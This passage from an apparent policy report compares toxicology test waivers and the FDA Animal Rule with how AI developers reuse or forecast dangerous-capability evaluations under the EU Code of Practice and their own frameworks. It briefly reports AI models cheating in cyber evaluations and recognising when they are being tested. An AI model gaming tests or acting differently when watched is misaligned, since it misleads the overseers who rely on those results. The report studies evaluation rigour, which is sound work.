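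Syngenta, a pesticide company, then wrote arguments for waiving the cancer studies of three new products before those studies were complete. The first product was a fungicide with 13 registered relatives, nine of which had caused tumours, mostly in the liver or thyroid. In shorter studies, the new fungicide had enlarged the same organs, and further experiments pointed to a well-known mechanism that operates only above a certain dose. Goetz and colleagues therefore considered liver and thyroid tumours plausible, but argued that they could still set a safe dose without a cancer study.

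To do this, they took the highest dose that had done no harm in a 90-day study, 51.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and divided it by 1,000. The 1,000 includes a factor of ten for the difference between 90 days and a lifetime. Among the 13 relatives, the harmless dose in the 90-day study was on average 4.2 times the harmless dose in the long-term study, so a factor of ten seemed cautious.

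The second product was an insecticide that blocks the production of fatty acids. It had only three close relatives, and their toxic effects did not match its own very well. Goetz and colleagues were still highly confident that a dose based on the 90-day studies would protect people. They were less confident about the third product, an insecticide that acts on nerves in a new way. Only two related chemicals had been through cancer studies, which had found several types of tumour in an inconsistent pattern. Goetz and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify a waiver.

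The cancer studies found a small number of liver tumours in mice given the fungicide, and no treatment-related tumours with either insecticide. The two waivers would therefore have been safe by the standard of the animal tests. The refusal was sensible given the evidence available at the time, but the resulting study found no treatment-related tumours.

Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Five of the six authors work for Syngenta, and the sixth works for a group that promotes alternatives to animal tests. Goetz and colleagues also identify a possible bias in the comparison chemicals. Public data come mainly from products that reached the market, so they may omit chemicals that companies abandoned because they were toxic, which could make a new product look safer than it is.

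### Replacing a skin test with an oral one

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used old results to justify a much simpler substitution. It had required makers of pesticide products to measure the dose that kills rats when applied once to the skin and the dose that kills them when swallowed. EPA uses the results to assign each product to one of four toxicity categories, which determine the label's warnings and the protective clothing that workers must wear. For its *Guidance for Waiving Acute Dermal Toxicity Tests for Pesticide Formulations* (2016), the agency and government toxicologists compared the two tests for 592 products containing 316 active ingredients.

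The oral and skin tests put 338 products (57 per cent) in the same category. The oral test gave a stricter category for 224 (38 per cent) and the skin test for 30 (5 per cent). Without the skin test, the label would therefore have been at least as protective for 95 per cent of the products, though more protective than necessary for 38 per cent.

EPA then examined the 30 products for which the oral test was too lenient. Two were consumer products that do not require protective clothing. Three had killed no rats at the highest dose tested, which was slightly too low to place them in the mildest category. For five more, a separate skin irritation test gave an equally strict or stricter category. Of the remaining 20, 11 contained ingredients for which EPA's wider risk assessments already required protective equipment. For the other nine, those assessments found no skin risk or hazard that would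 justify gloves. EPA concluded that the skin test added little or nothing to its decisions and began granting waivers.

There is much less evidence for very toxic products. Only five of the products fell into the two most dangerous skin categories, and the oral test placed two of them in a milder category. EPA also discounted the 30 disagreements for reasons it gave after seeing them, which is less convincing than applying a rule fixed beforehand. Still, the oral test and the other safety data remain in place, so the waiver does not depend on a prediction alone.

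At the time, EPA received about 200 to 300 of these skin tests a year, each using about ten animals, according to EPA (2016). EPA's *Guidance for Waiving Acute Dermal Toxicity Tests for Pesticide Technical Chemicals* (2021) extended the waiver to undiluted active ingredients, after a similar analysis of 249 of them.

### What the European record on read-across can show

The accuracy of read-across under REACH is harder to judge. The European Chemicals Agency rejected about half the arguments submitted with testing proposals, but it assesses the argument, and a badly documented prediction may still be correct. A plausible prediction may also be wrong, but once the agency accepts it, the company has no reason to run the animal test and nobody finds out. If the agency rejects an argument and asks for the test, the result does check the prediction, but only in the weaker cases. Measuring the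 accuracy of read-across fairly would require testing a sample of the accepted cases too.

### What made these checks possible

Each comparison depended on having many direct test results. EPA had both oral and skin results for hundreds of products. The drug companies could draw on decades of rat studies to decide which warning signs to look for, and they were still running new ones. No comparable set of results exists for the most dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping a novice make a lethal pathogen, so the proxy tasks used in place of direct tests are much harder to validate.

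Waivers also reduce this advantage, because once companies stop running a test, they produce no new results that could reveal mistakes like the one about the heart drug. Regulators could avoid this by still requiring the test for a small random sample of products.

Predictions looked much less accurate when they were fixed in advance. In hindsight, researchers had identified 98 per cent of the drugs that caused tumours in rats, but only a third of the drugs in the ICH study's "tumours likely in rats" group clearly caused them. These figures measure different things in different sets of drugs, so the gap is not an exact measure of hindsight bias. The estimated share of avoidable studies also fell, from 40–50 per cent to 27 per cent, although the later figure required every regulator to agree.

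Toxicology's substitutes also have the advantage that a drug stays the same molecule throughout a study and rats change little from one decade to the next. Even so, EPA preferred tests from the previous ten years, partly because the ingredients allowed in pesticides and the method for the oral test had changed. AI developers replace their models far more often, and better prompting or tools can change what an existing model can do. A substitute that worked for one generation of models may need checking again for the next.

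### When nobody can run the direct test

Testing some medical treatments raises a problem closer to that of testing bioweapon capability. Natural cases of inhaled anthrax are too rare for an ordinary trial, so to prove that a drug cures it, researchers would have to infect volunteers with a disease that often kills. In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the Animal Rule, which allows it to approve such treatments based on animal studies. The rule covers serious or life-threatening conditions caused by biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents, and applies only if human trials of effectiveness would be unethical and field trials are not feasible.

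The FDA sets four conditions for accepting animal studies as evidence that a drug works. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the drug prevents it. The drug must work in more than one animal species expected to respond as humans would, or in a single species understood well enough to predict the human response. The studies must measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness. Researchers must also have enough data on how the drug behaves in animals and humans to choose an effective human dose. The company still has to test the drug's safety in people, since it can do that without exposing them to anthrax.

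In December 2012 the FDA approved raxibacumab, an antibody that blocks one of the anthrax toxins, under this rule. Researchers had exposed rabbits and monkeys to anthrax spores and treated some of them once they became ill. At the approved dose, 44 per cent of the rabbits and 64 per cent of the monkeys survived, while every animal given a placebo died. The antibody's developer had also given it to healthy volunteers to check its safety and measure how much reached their blood.

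These studies show that the antibody works against real anthrax in two species. That it works equally well in people remains a prediction, and the FDA treats it as one after approval. The company must tell patients on the label that the evidence of effectiveness comes from animals, and the FDA can restrict distribution if safe use requires it. The company must also plan to study the treatment in patients as soon as this becomes ethical and feasible. For raxibacumab, such a study would require an anthrax outbreak or attack.

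## When can results be carried over from one AI model to another?

AI companies often release smaller, cheaper or slightly updated versions of models they have already tested. Repeating every dangerous-capability test on each version takes time and money, so a developer may prefer to reuse earlier results. If the tested model couldn't do something dangerous, a weaker version probably can't either, but that result is little evidence about what a stronger version can do.

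The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a formal rule for this kind of reuse. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies only to what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. According to the online copy of the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must carry out a full assessment before it puts such a model on the market. The company must identify the large-scale risks, analyse them (partly by testing the model), decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. Every company must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation.

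Appendix 2 of the chapter reduces a company's duties if the company can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model may meet this standard for biological weapons risk but not for cyber attack risk.

### The conditions in Appendix 2

A reference model must normally have been through the full assessment. The company must have found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. A model that was already on the market when the chapter was published can also be a reference model, even without such an assessment. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

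The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that it does if the reference model is its own, or if it has all the information it would need to assess another company's model in full, including the parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model). Otherwise, the company has to show that it knows enough.

To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must meet three conditions:

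- The company has looked for ways in which the model could cause harm and does not foresee any that differ materially from those of the reference model.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
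- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think that it is greater.

The company must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

Calling a reference model "safe" is slightly misleading, since a company may have judged its risks acceptable only because strong safeguards keep people from using a dangerous capability. That judgment would not carry over to a new model with the same capability and weaker safeguards.

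### Which duties fall away

The main exemption is from external evaluation. A company must normally have qualified outsiders test a model as part of the full assessment, unless it searches early and cannot find any. If the model qualifies under Appendix 2, the company does not need this outside testing. After release, it also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

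Companies also have fewer reporting duties for models that qualify. They must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, except for a model that qualifies on every risk they have identified. They do not have to publish a summary of the report on a model that qualifies, or a summary of their general safety framework if all their models qualify.

The company must still identify and analyse the risks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must protect the model from theft, unless a more capable model is already free for anyone to download. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report that explains how the new model and the reference model meet the conditions.

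The Code does not expressly exempt the company from its own dangerous-capability tests, though it lets companies match their effort to the risk, which may justify fewer tests on a small model. But most of what Appendix 2 removes is outside scrutiny, even though outsiders would be well placed to notice a difference the company had missed.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident suggests that its risks are unacceptable after all. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the duties it skipped. The grace period covers only those duties. If the company concludes that the new model's own risks are unacceptable, it must address them before proceeding, if necessary by withdrawing the model.

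### An example with invented scores

Suppose a company has fully assessed a frontier model and now wants to release a small, fast one. Some months later it updates the small model. The invented scores below show the percentage of tasks each model gets right.

| Benchmark | Frontier model | Small model | Updated small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 88 | 79 | 80 |
| Programming | 74 | 66 | 78 |
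| Finding faults in virology experiments | 61 | 51 | 52 |
| Breaking into practice computer systems | 52 | 38 | 45 |

The small model scores lower than the frontier model on everything. If it also has the same tools and safeguards, and the company foresees no new route to harm, the company can release it without external evaluation for either biological weapons or cyber attack.

The safety margin matters more when the scores are close. Suppose the virology test has 200 independent questions. If the frontier model scores 61 and the small model scores 51, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the frontier model's lead is 0.3 to 19.7 points, so the small model is very probably weaker. If the small model had scored 60, it would still have met the condition, but the interval would run from about 11 points worse than the frontier model to about 9 points better. A careful company would need a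 longer test or a wider gap. The Code does not specify how long the test or how wide the gap should be.

The updated model beats the frontier model at programming by four points. For biological weapons, the company could argue that this increase is too small to affect the risk much. That would be much harder to argue for cyberattacks, which depend heavily on programming. The company might therefore need external evaluators only for cyberattacks.

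The company could not have carried over results from its earlier models to the frontier model, because the frontier model outscored all of them. It could have used a competitor's stronger model as the reference if it had known enough about that model, which would be hard to show without the competitor's help. If a new model is clearly stronger than every possible reference, the company can't carry over results and has to test or predict the model's capabilities in some other way.

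Small increases could still add up. If the company released five models in a row, each two points better than the last at breaking into computer systems, it could call every step minor. The fifth would score 62, ten points more than the model that went through the full assessment. The Code probably prevents this, because a newer model can serve as the reference only if it has completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped external evaluation arguably has not. But the Code does not expressly rule it out, and a company could argue that its model had completed every part that applied. Comparing each release with the last model that had every test would solve this problem.

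### How the rule compares with read-across

Appendix 2 works much like read-across in toxicology, with the reference model as the source substance and the new model as the target. They differ mainly in what counts as similar. A toxicologist needs a chemical reason to expect two substances to behave alike. In the skin-allergy example from Cronin and Schultz, toxicologists could tell which differences mattered because they knew how the molecule binds to proteins. AI developers lack an equally good explanation of what makes a model skilled at planning an attack, so they rely mainly on scores.

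Toxicologists put little weight on overall similarity scores. Benchmarks are better evidence in one way, because they measure what a model does, while a chemical similarity score may compare only structures. The Code also requires benchmarks for the specific risk and a reference model at least as capable as the new one. Cronin and Schultz took the same precaution by looking for a source chemical at least as reactive as their target.

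A source substance is useful only if it has good test data. The Code is less strict, because a model already on sale in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the full assessment. This exception matters less over time, since it helps only new models that are no more capable than those of mid-2025.

Under both the chemicals rules and the Code, the company first assesses whether its own comparison is sound, and an authority can challenge that assessment. The European Chemicals Agency judges read-across against a published checklist, but the Code's Appendix 2 has no such checklist. An approved read-across can remove the need for an animal test, whereas the Code's exemption lets a company go without the external evaluators and public summary that might have exposed a poor comparison.

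Cronin and Schultz state uncertainty as a probability, while the Code uses words such as "negligible" and "minor". A probability would make it easier to see how doubts add up. Suppose a company is 90 per cent sure that the reference model lacks a capability, having tested it only on proxy tasks, and 95 per cent sure that the new model is no more capable. The company can then be only about 85 per cent sure that the new model lacks the capability.

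### When developers test again

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the company first releases a new frontier model externally. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, Google considers the model's origin, its size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Google measures the change from the last version it assessed in full, which makes a series of small improvements harder to miss.

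Google sets an alert threshold below each of its main capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), explains that if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The company tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a large jump in capability.

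Anthropic has relied more on testing at fixed intervals. Under its first policy, from 2023, it tested every three months and aimed for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in its models. In October 2024, after one round of tests finished three days late, it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided testing into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one.

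Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now commits to a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models and any internal models that could pose significant extra risk. In May, it refined how it updates the findings on individual models between reports. It has also promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model that clearly exceeds the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5.

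Testing on a fixed schedule can catch many small changes, such as better tools and prompting, that would not individually trigger a new test. It can also leave a powerful new model untested for months, which is a good reason to add a trigger based on capability. OpenAI, which releases models often, relies mainly on automated tests.

### What Google DeepMind has done with its Flash models

In December 2025, Google DeepMind based its safety decision for Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, on tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", which had not reached any critical level.

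In February 2026 Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro in full. The model reached the alert threshold only for cyber attack, and extra tests in that area put it below the critical level. In May, the company's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) relied on those results, although the new model was not weaker in every way. It did better than 3.1 Pro on a test of programming through a command line (76.2 per cent against 70.3) and worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions (40.2 per cent against 44.4).

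By July the Flash line had moved further ahead. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) shows the new model beating 3.1 Pro on every test in its benchmark table, including a set of long software engineering tasks where it scored 49 per cent against 12. Google DeepMind still relied on 3.1 Pro's results because, it said, the new model "does not have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas covered by its framework. The company ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash and found both below the critical level.

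Google DeepMind no longer claimed that the new model was weaker overall, only that it was not materially better at dangerous tasks. This may well be true, but the published benchmarks cannot confirm it, because none of them tests weapons knowledge or cyber attack. A rise from 12 to 49 per cent in software engineering would also be hard to call minor under Appendix 2 of the Code. However, Google DeepMind was applying its own framework and did not claim the Code's exemption in the card.

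In August Google DeepMind fully assessed its next model, which it had built on 3.6 Flash. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for cyber attack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In both scenarios tested, some experts obtained accurate, usable information covering the whole route to harm. The company still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it to get certain details.

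This result is reassuring about 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. A generally stronger model built on them did not reach a critical level, so they probably would not have done so either. But the Gemini series had crossed the alert threshold for weapons at some point after February, and either of the two earlier models might already have been over it. (Google had also revised its framework in April, so the two full assessments may not be strictly comparable.)

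In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on the results for 3.7 Flash and again gave the lack of a material increase as the reason. This is harder to justify by the company's own reasoning, which is that a developer can assume the next model is safe if the last one stayed below the alert threshold. 3.7 Flash had reached that threshold in two areas. The cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash reported additional cyber tests for this reason, but the 3.8 Flash card reports no additional tests for cyber attack or weapons.

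### Can models with equal scores differ in danger?

The main objection to reusing results is that two models with the same benchmark scores may still pose different risks. One might have better tools, extra training in laboratory methods, or weaker safeguards.

The Code partly deals with this. A company must compare a single version of each model, so a comparison made without a tool does not cover a later version that has the tool. The company must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially changes what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update and the full assessment behind it before release.

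These rules work well for differences the company knows about, but a company that runs only quick benchmarks may miss others. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about the same as 3.1 Pro on tests of stealth, but better on tests of situational awareness, which includes recognising when it is being tested. A developer who had run only the stealth tests would have thought the two models equally risky in this area.

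Results may not carry over even between two settings of the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a mode called Deep Think that uses more computation to reason. When Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of that computation, the model did considerably worse on cyber tests with Deep Think than without it. A developer could therefore be wrong to test only Deep Think, even though it might reasonably expect that mode to be the more dangerous one.

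Scores can also change with the way testers run a benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.3 per cent on the command-line programming test in the card published in May and 73.8 per cent in the one published in July, although both cards named the same supporting software. This reduced its gap behind 3.5 Flash from 5.9 points to 2.4. A developer who wants to show that one model is no better than another should therefore test both together, with the same tools and equal effort to elicit their abilities. Otherwise the new model may look weaker only because the testers tried less hard with it. Testers should also use versions that rarely refuse requests, and compare the safeguards separately.

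The objection limits when a developer should reuse results, but does not rule it out. The case for reuse is strong when the new model is a smaller version of a tested one, has the same tools and safeguards, and scores clearly lower on everything. It is much weaker when the risk is cyber attack and the developer has trained the new model to be better at programming. The developer can then reuse the results for other risks and run new tests for cyber attack, as Google DeepMind did in May and July.

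Developers have already built the tests for the stronger model, so they could also check their predictions by occasionally choosing an exempt model at random, testing it in full and publishing the result.

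## Can a dangerous capability be forecast from general benchmarks or past trends?

When a new model is clearly stronger than any tested before, its developer can't reuse older results. The developer can still try to predict what the model will be able to do from evidence that takes less work to gather than a dangerous-capability test. This evidence may be the amount of computation used in training, the model's scores on general benchmarks, or the rate at which earlier models improved. Forecasts from computation or past trends are possible before the model exists, but a forecast from benchmark scores requires a trained model.

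### Forecasts from training computation

Developers track a language model's training by its loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls in a regular way as training uses more computation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives this relationship, called a scaling law, for a developer who divides a fixed budget of computation in the best way between a larger model and more training data:

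L − E = A × C^(−k)

L is the loss, C is the computation, and E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. The developer estimates E, A and k from small training runs. If k were 0.15, ten times as much computation would cut the part of the loss above E by about 29 per cent.

A low loss isn't dangerous in itself, so a safety forecast also has to get from computation to performance on a task. A common choice is an S-shaped curve:

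score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × log C + b))

The score starts near zero, rises fastest around 50 and levels off near 100 per cent. Forecasters fit the curve's parameters, a and b, to the scores of existing models and assume that the next model will lie on the same curve.

Researchers have found that the first relationship, between computation and loss, holds over many orders of magnitude. The relationship between loss and task performance is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. A differently shaped curve might fit some of the other cases, but a forecaster has to choose the shape before seeing the large model's result. *Neural Neural Scaling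 Laws* (2026) lists many attempts to improve predictions of task performance, but still describes making them reliable as a challenge. *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites a survey that found scaling laws built from small models unreliable, which is a serious problem for a method meant to save the cost of training large ones.

The amount of computation used to train a model is still useful as a rough filter. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to identify the models that may pose the largest risks.

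### Forecasts from benchmark scores

Two models trained with the same computation can differ greatly in ability, because one developer may have better methods or data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided this problem in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by starting from what finished models can do. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, their method reduces each model's scores on many benchmarks to a few underlying abilities. These then take the place of computation in the S-shaped curve:

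score on a new task = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + b))

Each s is one of the model's abilities, and each weight w shows how much the new task depends on it. Forecasters estimate the weights from models that have already attempted the task, and can then predict a new model's result from its ordinary benchmark scores. Ruan and his co-authors reported that this worked well even for agents.

The method assumes that the task depends on the same abilities, in the same proportions, for new models as for old ones. Extra training in laboratory methods could make this assumption false. The weights also depend on earlier models' results. For bioweapons, those results exist only on proxy tasks, so the method can predict only proxy scores.

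Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested several forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next one. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted a benchmark score from the main ability behind a model's other scores, and 10.2 points when they predicted it from training computation.

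Scores on these benchmarks are easier to predict than performance on a single skill because each benchmark combines many questions. Pimpale and colleagues cite work by Owen, who could predict combined performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones. A dangerous capability may well behave more like an individual task.

### Forecasts from successive models

To look further ahead, Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the best models' benchmark scores from their release dates or training computation. They did this both directly and in two steps, first predicting a measure of general ability and then converting it into a benchmark score. The two measures they used were the main ability behind benchmark scores and the Elo rating, which ranks models by people's votes for the better of two models' answers. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

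| Starting point | Direct forecast | By way of Elo rating | By way of benchmark ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best two-step forecasts, perhaps because it reflects better training methods as well as more computation. However, some of the forecasts covered only two months, and few models are the best of their time, so the table is weak evidence of accuracy over a year or more.

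Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how well agents would do in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, they expected agents to score 54 per cent with simple supporting software and 87 per cent with the best available. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench, a set of cyber exercises, were 55 and 66 per cent. They predicted that agents would reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best software, but almost two years later, in January 2028, with the simple kind. For a test of AI research skills, their 95 per cent interval for when agents would reach expert level ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

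METR, a research non-profit, uses a measure that is easier to interpret than a percentage. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a given probability, often 50 per cent. If the horizon doubles every T months, its length after t months is:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/T)

This formula assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will continue at the same rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025, with signs of recent acceleration. It suggests comparing independent trends, such as computation and benchmark scores, and being less confident when they diverge.

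*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and extended its trend to October 2028. The projected score corresponded to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast doesn't model what drives the trend, so a shortage of computing power or a speed-up from AI systems that help with AI research could make it wrong.

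The choice of curve can matter even more. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and predicted that progress would soon level off. This curve matched past results better than METR's exponential, but it also had more adjustable parameters, which make a close match easier.

### The cyber trend that models outran

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks their time horizons for cyber attack. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. This time horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

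According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, and the second by about 5.9.

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 minutes, and a government wants its defences ready before a model can complete eight-hour tasks. The horizon would have to grow thirtyfold, or 4.9 doublings. The government would have 39 months to prepare under the November estimate, but only 23 under the revised February estimate.

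In April 2026, two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said in May that it did not know whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) ranked the two models' gains among the largest AISI had observed since testing began.

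AISI had not claimed that the curve would predict future models, and it lists several weaknesses in the estimate. It had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite could barely measure how good it was. The curve was also fitted to only a few models. When AISI left out any one of the models released before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is a good check on the past trend, but it can't show whether a new model will follow it.

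Another weakness turned out to matter a good deal. To keep results comparable, AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text in which models read and write. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), a later update, it raised the limit to 50 million. The estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, this sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress. (The 14-hour figure is also longer than the 12-hour maximum that AISI gave for its tasks in May, so it is itself an extrapolation.)

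Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend for models from the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. At that steeper rate, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year. The real figure may differ, because AISI fitted the two trends to different sets of models. But the measured speed of progress depends in part on how much computation the testers allow.

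Test results can also overstate a capability. On 21 July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may pass a task without having the skill the task is meant to measure.

Other estimates also vary with the period they cover. Peters found a doubling time of about five months in June 2025, as he later reported in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later used the same general method and tested ten security professionals for comparison. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). For software engineering, AISI calculates from METR's data that horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos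 Preview included. The plateau predicted by the S-shaped curve had therefore not appeared by May.

These trends all show rapid progress, but they don't show when a model will cross a particular threshold, and AISI says its own evidence can't do so. Its tasks also don't show how well a model would do against real systems with active defenders.

### Why thresholds are hard to forecast

A smooth improvement in each part of a task can produce a sudden improvement in the whole. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a mistake at any step ends the attack. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the attack in 3 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds in 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent in 52 per cent. Someone who looked only at completed attacks would see little change for a long time, then a rapid rise.

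AISI tests models on an attack of this length in a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, these results would correspond to success rates of 96.3 and 98.4 per cent per step. A difference of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate.

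Real attacks are less regular, because models can sometimes recover from mistakes and one step may be much harder than the rest. On the same network, an openly available model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Testers who record partial progress can see that a model is getting closer, but they may not know how soon it will get past the step that stops it. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite, although their average scores rose.

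Benchmarks also stop being informative as models approach full marks. If scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, moving from 98 to 99 per cent requires a larger gain in ability than moving from 50 to 60. But on a 200-question test, one percentage point is only two questions, which could easily be luck. For this reason, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses benchmark scores to estimate how much a model helps an attacker, excludes benchmarks on which models already score nearly full marks. Switching to a harder benchmark solves the problem for a while, but forecasters then have few past results for estimating a trend. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the ranking, and that group keeps changing.

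New training methods can break a trend. Pimpale and colleagues fitted most of their forecasts to models that had improved mainly through larger initial training. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this approach might make their forecasts too low. AISI's faster cyber trend begins with these reasoning models. Forecasters can refit their curves once several models have been built with the new method, but by then one of those models may already have crossed the threshold.

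### From a small test to wide use

A forecast can also cover how a single model will behave once many more people use it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000. A test with 100 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of producing one. Among 100,000 prompts from users, at least one dangerous answer is almost certain.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. For each prompt they measure the probability of a dangerous answer, even if the model did not give one when tested. They then take the ten most dangerous prompts and extrapolate to a larger number. If p(n) is the highest probability expected among n prompts, the formula is:

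−log p(n) = A × n^(−k)

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this kind of forecast on four of the company's models with questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their method underestimated the danger of the worst prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

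The method assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test, but attackers who learn from failed attempts will try different ones. To save computation, the tests also mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer would help anyone. Within those limits, the method can show that a safeguard will probably fail at scale, but it can't predict what knowledge a later model will have.

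### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

For biological weapons, developers often want to predict uplift, which normally requires a trial with human participants. Such trials can take months, while new models appear much more often. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to predict the results of new ones. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with the AI system divided by their performance without it, and suggest a regression of this form:

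U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β shows how much uplift changes when that score changes. The benchmarks would differ by risk. For biological weapons, forecasters might use biology exams and tests of instruction-following, and for cyber attacks, they might use tests of coding and exploit writing.

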